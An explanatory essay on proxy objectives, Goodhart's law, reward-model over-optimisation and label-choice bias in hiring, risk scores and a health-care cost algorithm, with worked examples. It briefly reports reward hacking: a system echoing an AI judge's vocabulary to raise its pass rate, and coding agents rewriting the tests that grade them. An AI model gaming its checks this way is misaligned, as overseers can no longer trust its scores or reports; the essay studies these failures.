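# Over-Optimised Proxy Objectives and Hidden Bias in AI Decisions

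## Objectives, proxies and bias: the basic ideas

Machine-learning systems help decide who gets a job interview, which patients get extra care, what appears in a social media feed and how a chatbot answers a question. Their builders usually want something hard to measure, such as good employees or useful answers, but training requires a number. So they pick something countable that seems close enough, such as a cost, a click or a rating, and train the system to do well on that. Much of the time this works. When it fails, the system can score very well while serving people badly, and the harm often falls more on some groups than on others.

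*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that receives thousands of applications for every job. The company uses its current employees' résumés and performance reviews to train a model that predicts review scores from résumés, then ranks applicants by their predicted scores. To check that the tool is fair, it runs standard fairness tests on employee records that it kept out of training. Suppose the tool passes these tests.

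This is less reassuring than it sounds. What the company wants is good employees. That is the *target*: what the people who build or use a system actually want from it. The review score is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that the system learns to predict or maximise in place of the target. Managers wrote the reviews, and managers' reviews are often discriminatory. For some groups they track the quality of the work less closely, and they also run too low. The fairness tests compare the tool's predictions with those same reviews, so they cannot reveal the problem. (Machine-learning papers muddy the vocabulary by using "target variable" for whatever a model predicts, which is the proxy.)

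Now suppose the company lets the tool choose whom to invite, and gives it a point each time a manager later gives the new recruit a top rating. The point is an *extrinsic reward*, a score that a learning system receives from outside, whether from a designer's rule, a user's behaviour or a rater. The trained system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its outputs or actions (here, whom to invite).

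### How training pursues a number

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers. For each past employee, the company has a résumé, x, and a rating, y, which serves as the label. The model uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn x into a prediction, f(x). The training program compares predictions with labels and computes an overall error, often the average of (f(x) − y)². It then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls the program that does the fitting the "trainer" and the resulting scoring rule the "screener". People tend to argue about the screener, although the choice of what to predict is made when building the trainer.

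What does the finished screener predict? With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the lowest squared error comes from giving each résumé the average rating of people with that résumé. Write a rating as

y = q + b + noise,

where q is the quality of the person's work and b is the manager's lean for or against people like them. If the noise averages out, the best prediction is the average of q for that résumé plus the average of b for that résumé. More data will not shrink the second part. If b were the same for everybody, it would shift all the scores equally and leave the ranking alone. The trouble starts when b differs between groups and the résumé contains hints about group membership, because a model that picks up those hints predicts ratings better. Nobody has to tell it to discriminate.

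Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of correct answers. The system produces an output and receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Over many rounds, this raises the average reward. The company's tool would be given the number of points its own list of invitations scored, but never the ideal list.

Both procedures are forms of optimisation, in which a program changes parameters to improve one number. Anything the company cares about that does not affect that number has no effect on training. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues describe algorithms as "exceedingly sensitive" to the choice of objective.

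Training a language model takes an extra step because no ready-made number measures how good an answer is. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons to score outputs, and its scores then serve as the reward for training another model. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes such a model as an imperfect proxy for human intentions, so it is the same kind of measure as review scores and clicks.

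### Three meanings of bias

As Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, "bias" is an overloaded word. In statistics, it means systematic error in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, while one whose readings vary by up to two kilos either way is only noisy.

Complaints about hiring tools usually concern *group bias*, the unequal treatment of groups. If managers rate women half a point below men for the same work, the error has a direction and also falls on one group. In arguments about news feeds and chatbots, "bias" often has a third meaning, a slant in content or opinion, such as more posts from one party or answers that favour one side of a disputed question. A slant is not necessarily an error, and anyone who calls it one must first say what an unslanted mix would look like.

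Even the first two meanings of bias can apply separately. Mitchell and colleagues discuss tools that estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. The usual proxy for crime is re-arrest. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group after the same offence, the data overstate that group's crime, a measurement error that better records could in principle remove. But perfectly accurate data would still reflect how a society defines crime and how it treats the people it polices.

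### Counting for fairness

Auditors look for group bias by counting outcomes. In an invented example, a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. It rates each applicant's chance of doing well in the job as either 80% or 20%, and the company interviews everyone with the high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, interviewed | 50 (40 would do well) | 20 (16 would do well) |
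| Low score, turned away | 50 (10 would do well) | 80 (16 would do well) |
| Total who would do well | 50 | 32 |

*Calibration* means that people with the same score have, on average, the same outcome, whatever their group. The tool is calibrated because 80% of high scorers in each group would do well (40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B), as would 20% of low scorers in each group.

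*Equal error rates* require the tool to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, which it does not do. It turns away good applicants less often in group A (10 of 50, or 20%) than in group B (16 of 32, or 50%). The company interviews unsuitable applicants more often in group A (10 of 50, or 20%) than in group B (4 of 68, or 6%).

Under *equal selection rates*, the company would interview the same share of each group. Here it interviews 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

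In general, even a better designer could not satisfy all of these at once. Suppose the company required the same error rates for group B as for group A. It would then interview about 26 of group B's 32 good applicants and about 14 of the 68 others, so an interviewee from group B would have roughly a 65% chance of doing well, against 80% for one from group A. Equalising the selection rates would lower group B's figure further. To interview 50 people from group B, the company would have to add 30 low scorers, and only about 22 of the 50 would do well.

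The arithmetic is an instance of a theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). The theorem concerns calibration and two balance conditions, which require that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. (In the example, the good applicants average 68% in group A and 50% in group B.) A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same underlying rate of positive outcomes. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to scores assigned by people as well as by software.

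The background was a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied, also correctly, that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

The theorem constrains only a single score. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can be combined with a separate yes-or-no decision that has equal error rates across groups, including in the case of COMPAS. In the invented example, the company could equalise the error rates without changing any scores. It would interview about 34 of the 50 high scorers in group A, chosen at random, and all 20 high scorers in group B plus six or seven randomly chosen low scorers from that group. However, this means applying a different rule to each group, and about 16 high scorers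 in group A would lose their interviews through random selection.

These counts assume that somebody knows who would do well, but the company has only the ratings. Suppose 40 people in group B would really do well, and the ratings miss eight of them, all among the low scorers. The tool is perfectly calibrated against the ratings, but of the people in group B who score 20%, 30% would really do well. Fawkes and colleagues worked out how far faulty data could distort the common fairness measures. Equal selection rates held up best, because calculating them doesn't require the outcome. Measures of how often positive predictions come true, which are closely related to calibration, were the most fragile.

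### Where the idea came from

People suspected that measures become less reliable when used as targets long before machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks chose whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily and used it to guide policy. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart called this a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, though many sources, including *Elephant in the Room*,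 credit it to Goodhart. Strathern's "target" is a proxy that people have started to pursue. Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. In the same period, the psychologist Donald Campbell was arguing that the more a social statistic matters to decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. One of Campbell's examples was a school experiment in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to the test. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so rewards that look foolish can be sensible.

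### Four causes

These writers were describing people, who notice what earns a reward and adjust their behavior. A training program can go wrong without any such motive. The term "Goodhart's law" now covers failures that require quite different repairs, and the hiring tool could suffer from any of four of them.

The company may have chosen a *wrong objective*. The proxy then differs from the target from the start, and even a perfect prediction of the proxy would be biased. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will tend to score lower by that definition, however well they do the job. In the 1980s, a program at a British medical school learned from past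 admissions decisions and reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. An American health-care algorithm also had a wrong objective, because it predicted costs instead of medical need. Many commercial hiring tools may have the same problem. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined what the vendors of these tools choose to predict and the risks of those choices.

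In cases of *too much optimisation*, the proxy is a decent guide over the ordinary range and fails only when training or selection pushes it to extremes, so stopping earlier would have given a better result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this in a very simple model, where the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the problem stays weak. If very large discrepancies are more common than in a normal distribution, maximising the measure can harm the goal.

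A *misleading cue* can do damage even when the label is correct and the optimisation is moderate, because the fault lies in what the model uses to predict the label. If the firm's best engineers all happened to apply through one agency with a distinctive résumé layout, a model could predict their ratings from the layout. It would pass tests on the firm's old records but fail once the agency changed its template.

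The last cause, *self-altered data*, appears only once decisions affect the records and behaviour used in the next round of training. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will send them back. Applicants also change their behaviour in response to decisions. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model people who alter their own data, at some cost, to suit a prediction rule fitted to unaltered data.

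Biased past decisions can lead an algorithm to favour the group that was discriminated against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a hiring manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants than for white ones, so the few Black applicants who are hired are unusually strong. The more biased the manager was, the higher the productivity that an algorithm trained on the productivity of those hired will predict for Black applicants, and the more of them it will recommend.

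The same dataset is often biased for more than one reason. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. In 69% of them the recorded outcome was a questionable proxy, and in 85% the outcomes covered only a selected part of the population. A third problem, also found in 85%, is that the institution's other decisions influence the outcome it is trying to predict. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default, and its records then show the group to be a worse risk.

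## Why optimising a proxy harder can make results worse

*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where further gains on it lower the target. To put this exactly, let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, meaning how well its outputs serve the target, and let Ĵ(π) be its average proxy reward. Training produces a series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, counts a step as over-optimisation when

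Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) but J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ).

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "over-optimisation" more loosely, to include optimisation that has merely stopped helping. Wahi describes a case where the difference matters. A system had to find defects and explain its findings to an AI judge. A new prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. This is reward hacking, but it is not over-optimisation in the strict sense because nothing got worse.

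### Five possible answers

The simplest way to optimise against a score is *best-of-n sampling*. A model writes n answers, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. Wahi works through a case with five possible answers, which is small enough to calculate exactly.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
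| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy reward is nearly accurate for the three common answers but badly wrong for the two rare ones. Since e has the highest proxy reward, it is selected whenever it appears at least once among the n samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 4% for 8 samples and 47% for 128. The same reasoning gives the probability of selecting each of the other answers, and the averages follow from these probabilities.

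| Samples (n) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 32 | 0.899 | 0.491 |
| 128 | 0.957 | 0.261 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The true reward more than doubles by n = 8, because selection mostly replaces the worthless answer a with the good answer c. After that, selection mostly replaces c with d and e, and by 128 samples the user is worse off than with no selection.

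An ordinary check of the scorer would not have caught this, because the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.93 across the original model's answers. The correlation is −0.98 across the answers that best-of-32 selects, because the same scorer is now applied to a different mix of answers.

Results can also get worse as soon as optimisation begins. Wahi's second proxy makes its largest error on the most common answer, *a*, which is worthless but scores 0.90. Using that proxy to choose the better of just two samples cuts the average true reward from 0.309 to 0.179.

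### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

*Regressional* failure happens because the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for error in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, which produces a tall team but not the best one.

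*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it was a good guide. More training makes a runner faster, but only until it starts to cause injuries.

In *causal* failure, the proxy is correlated with the target but does not cause it. Children from homes with many books tend to read well, but delivering books to a home may improve a child's reading very little.

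*Adversarial* failure requires somebody, or some system, to game the proxy, like the contractors in Texarkana who taught pupils the answers to the test.

Of the causes of bias described earlier, too much optimisation is the closest to extremal failure. Causal failure resembles the misleading cue, and adversarial failure can produce self-altered data.

Only some of these mechanisms can make the true reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a simple result about the regressional kind. Suppose the proxy equals the true value X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Then a candidate whose score is s points above average has a true value that is, on average,

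s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points above average. If the two variances are equal, half of any lead in the score is real and half is luck. A higher score still means a higher expected true value, so selection of this kind disappoints people without ever making them worse off.

Ratings that are noisier for one group can produce group bias, and harder selection makes that bias larger. Suppose a company rates two groups of applicants of equal size, with the same average ability and a variance in ability of 1, but the ratings are noisier for group B (noise variance 1) than for group A (noise variance 0.25). If the company interviews everyone who scores at least one point above average, it interviews about 1.3 times as many people from B as from A. If it raises the bar to three points, the ratio rises to about 4.6. The bias favours group B in this example, and the company overestimates the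 people it picks from B by more than those it picks from A.

### Measuring the distance from the starting point

To say how hard someone has optimised a language model, researchers usually measure how far its behaviour has moved. The standard measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the trained policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

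where the sum runs over all possible outputs y and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. If a model used to answer formally half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It becomes infinite if the new policy produces something that the old one never could.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound. For eight samples it gives 1.20, while the exact figure in the five-answer example is 1.11. The KL divergence grows slowly because the formula is logarithmic, reaching about 6 for a thousand samples and only about 10 for 60,000.

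### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to plot true reward against KL, but asking people to judge that many answers would have cost too much. Instead of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

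With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how quickly the early gains arrive, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula becomes R(d) = d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where R peaks at 1. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height, but by the formula it is the position.) Gao and colleagues scaled gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the best result in this example is one standard deviation better than the start. The gain falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4. At d = 5, the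 model is 1.25 standard deviations worse than before optimisation.

Best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, a KL of 4, which takes about 147 samples per question. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million, and few people will ever run it that far. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit, because each update starts from the last one and the distance keeps accumulating. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more slowly. Because the two methods increase KL at such different rates, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare them.

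The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down less. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Training on the same labels four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many labels improved it considerably. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

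These curves are averages, and results on single questions are less regular. One model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy ranked "a sponge" best out of ten answers, and the gold model also scored it highly. When there were a hundred answers to choose from, the proxy ranked "a tornado" best.

Gao and colleagues mainly suspected that extremal failure made the curves turn down, since regressional failure with normal noise cannot do so. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure, and warned that the curves might stop holding once models became strong enough for it. That warning still looks sound. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys a literature that now includes coding agents rewriting the tests that grade them.

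A bigger limitation is that the gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment measured the gap between a proxy and its labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later work has changed

Removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem of over-optimisation. Some newer training methods do without one and adjust the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Its measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, which is another stand-in for human judgement.

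The 2022 experiments left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever picks the pairs for comparison does not know the rewards in advance. Under those assumptions, the limit applies to every training method. The limit levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, because it describes the best achievable result rather than the result of careless optimisation.

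The permitted distance should grow with log M, so doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, 500 times as many, raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this result is stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root, though tests on the two larger proxies did favour the square root. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a calculation that imitates KL-penalised training by reweighting sampled answers. They did not use full reinforcement learning or human labels.

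### When a limit on distance protects, and when it does not

Developers commonly add a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as a policy moves away from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, although they suspected that this result depends on the training settings.

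The guarantee from a distance limit depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the errors all lie within a range of width W, moving the policy a KL distance of K changes the average error by at most W√(K/2). With W = 1 and K = 0.02, the average error changes by at most 0.1. This limits how misleading the proxy can become, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy improves.

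The guarantee fails when the proxy's errors can be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), concludes that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error, in which the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the original model gives an answer that the proxy overrates by more than x points with probability 1/x², and that such answers are otherwise of ordinary quality.

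- Shift 1% of the model's output to answers overrated by more than 1,000 points. The average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points or so, at a KL cost of about 0.08.
- Shift only 0.1% to answers overrated by more than a million points. The reward now rises by about 1,000 points or more, and the KL cost falls to about 0.02.

As this continues, the proxy reward grows without limit while the policy gets ever closer to the original. The true reward barely changes, so the high proxy score is misleading. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2σ.

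Heavy tails can also make optimising the measure actively harmful. In the simple model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, if the discrepancy between measure and goal has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. It is hard to tell which case applies, because errors that appear once in a million answers rarely appear in a test set.

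### What the proxy leaves out

The results so far concern errors in a score, but a proxy can also measure some of what people care about perfectly and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case in a model where increasing any of several attributes of the world makes things better, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy covers only some of them.

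One of their examples is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, that no attribute can go below zero, and that the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. Optimising the proxy helps at first, because its two attributes start very low. At 5, 5, 5 and 5 the total reaches 20, the best possible. But reducing diversity and well-being further still increases the proxy, so the process continues until the feed reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

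Their first theorem generalises this outcome. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the optimiser could trade some of an omitted attribute for a little more of an included one.

Under the second, stronger theorem, optimisation can become arbitrarily harmful if two assumptions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable. This is true, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns and a few technical conditions are met. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall very low.

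Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds both assumptions troublesome. If the attributes the proxy omits cannot fall very far, fully optimising the proxy may still leave people better off than before. The first assumption rules out any measure of value with a floor, but proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that complete optimisation ends below the starting point. For example, if a university department counts publications, many more papers might make up for somewhat less significant ones, but no number of papers would make up for papers of no significance at all. Actual Balance seems more credible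 than the original assumption because it doesn't require unlimited losses. However, it concerns only the long run and doesn't show when the decline begins.

Neth also shows that the first theorem covers proxies that correlate with the target but share no attribute with it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025), which Neth cites, proposes a definition of reward hacking for such proxies and a way to reduce it. The five-answer example shows why they need special treatment, since a correlation of 0.93 under the original model gave no protection once the proxy was used to select answers.

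### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets out a stronger guarantee. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are any two policies where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. With an unhackable proxy, increasing the proxy reward could never reduce the true reward, however the policy was trained.

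Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because even though it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks cleaning fewer rooms above cleaning more.

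That second result holds only if the robot follows a fixed plan. It can fail if the robot is allowed to choose at random. For example, one plan is to clean just the attic every day, and another is to clean the bedroom and kitchen on a random 90% of days and nothing on the rest. The first plan scores higher on the proxy, with 1 point a day against an average of 0.9, but it gives the owner only 1 clean room a day against an average of 1.8.

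A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all policies equally. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. If the robot has only finitely many policies to choose from, useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist.

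The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

### Does every proxy fail?

Some proxies do no harm however hard they are optimised. Wahi gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so optimising against it is harmless. Wahi also reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of selection at the time of use, which found four possible patterns. The true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

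*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) examines how often optimising a proxy harder makes results worse. The researchers generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, paired a true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. This shows that an imperfect proxy is not enough on its own to cause a drop, but the exact percentage is a poor guide to hiring tools or chatbots because it depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards.

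One explanation is geometric. Every possible policy can be represented as a point in a solid with flat faces, where the coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction, and optimising means moving as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy through the interior improves both at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

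The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training, based on an assumed upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. If θ is 30 degrees, that is half the unobstructed rate. This guarantees that the true reward has not started to fall, provided the actual angle is no larger than θ. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. Stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to work in the worst case.

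Limited optimisation can therefore be worthwhile, but the result can depend heavily on when it stops, as Neth's toy example shows. A society values happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, but can measure only happiness. Neither can go below zero, and the society can reach any state where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. If it starts with 2 of each, it can raise happiness to 4 without giving up any beauty, which increases the total value from 4 to 6, out of a possible 6.6. To gain the last quarter-point of happiness, it has to give up all its beauty, and the total drops to about 4.25. That is still slightly better than where it started, but a society that started with 3 of each would end up worse off.

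Neth argues against maximising any fixed proxy, but the paper also supports a case for using one. People resort to proxies because the real objective is difficult or expensive to measure, and any comparison should count that difficulty and expense. In the toy example, fully optimising happiness falls about 2.4 points short of the best possible state. If the effort of learning to measure beauty would outweigh a gain of 2.4 points, the crude proxy is the better choice. To show that a proxy shouldn't be used, a critic has to say how difficult or expensive the alternative would be, as well as that the proxy is imperfect.

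The defence is weaker when nobody can tell where the peak is. Neth's most modest remedy is to optimise until things get worse, stop, and look for a better proxy. This requires some independent sense of whether the target is going up or down, but not a full measurement of it. The harm may arrive late, though, and other causes may hide it. A company that plans to switch off its hiring tool at the first sign of weaker recruits may have to wait a year to see their work, and by then the tool will have chosen the next year's recruits.

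## Bias from the choice of what to predict or maximise

Stopping early does not help when a proxy is wrong from the start. The best-documented case is a program that American hospitals and insurers use to decide which patients get extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers could also show why, because they had access, rare for outside auditors, to the program's inputs, its scores, the outcome its makers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

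### A program that ranked patients by cost

The program picks candidates for "high-risk care management", a scheme that gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. The large academic hospital in the study automatically marked patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It asked primary care doctors to consider other patients above the 55th, and did not consider the rest.

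The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The program was close to calibrated for cost and would have passed a standard check.

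The score was far from calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients' 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over the past few months) was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research, these differences imply death rates about 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

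The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but they needed more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the remaining inputs were enough to predict the lower costs.

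Some obvious checks would have been misleading. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. They also made up 17.7% of patients above the 97th percentile but only 11.9% of the sample, so anyone who compared selection rates would have concluded that the program favoured them.

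Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the shortfall with a simulation. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is a benchmark, not a forecast of what a better program would achieve, because the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance.

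### What a different label does

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new programs on two thirds of the data and tested them on the other third. The programs differed only in the label they predicted. One predicted total costs, another "avoidable" costs (those of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each program placed in its top 3%.

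| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three programs look similar on the usual measures, and each predicts the other two outcomes fairly well. But the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubles from the first row to the last.

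This is *label-choice bias*, which arises when the outcome chosen for prediction differs from the target, and differs more for some groups than for others. The difference between groups matters because, as with the managers' ratings, an equal error for everybody would not change the ranking. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) likewise uses "label bias" only for cases in which the relationship between the proxy and what it stands for varies systematically.

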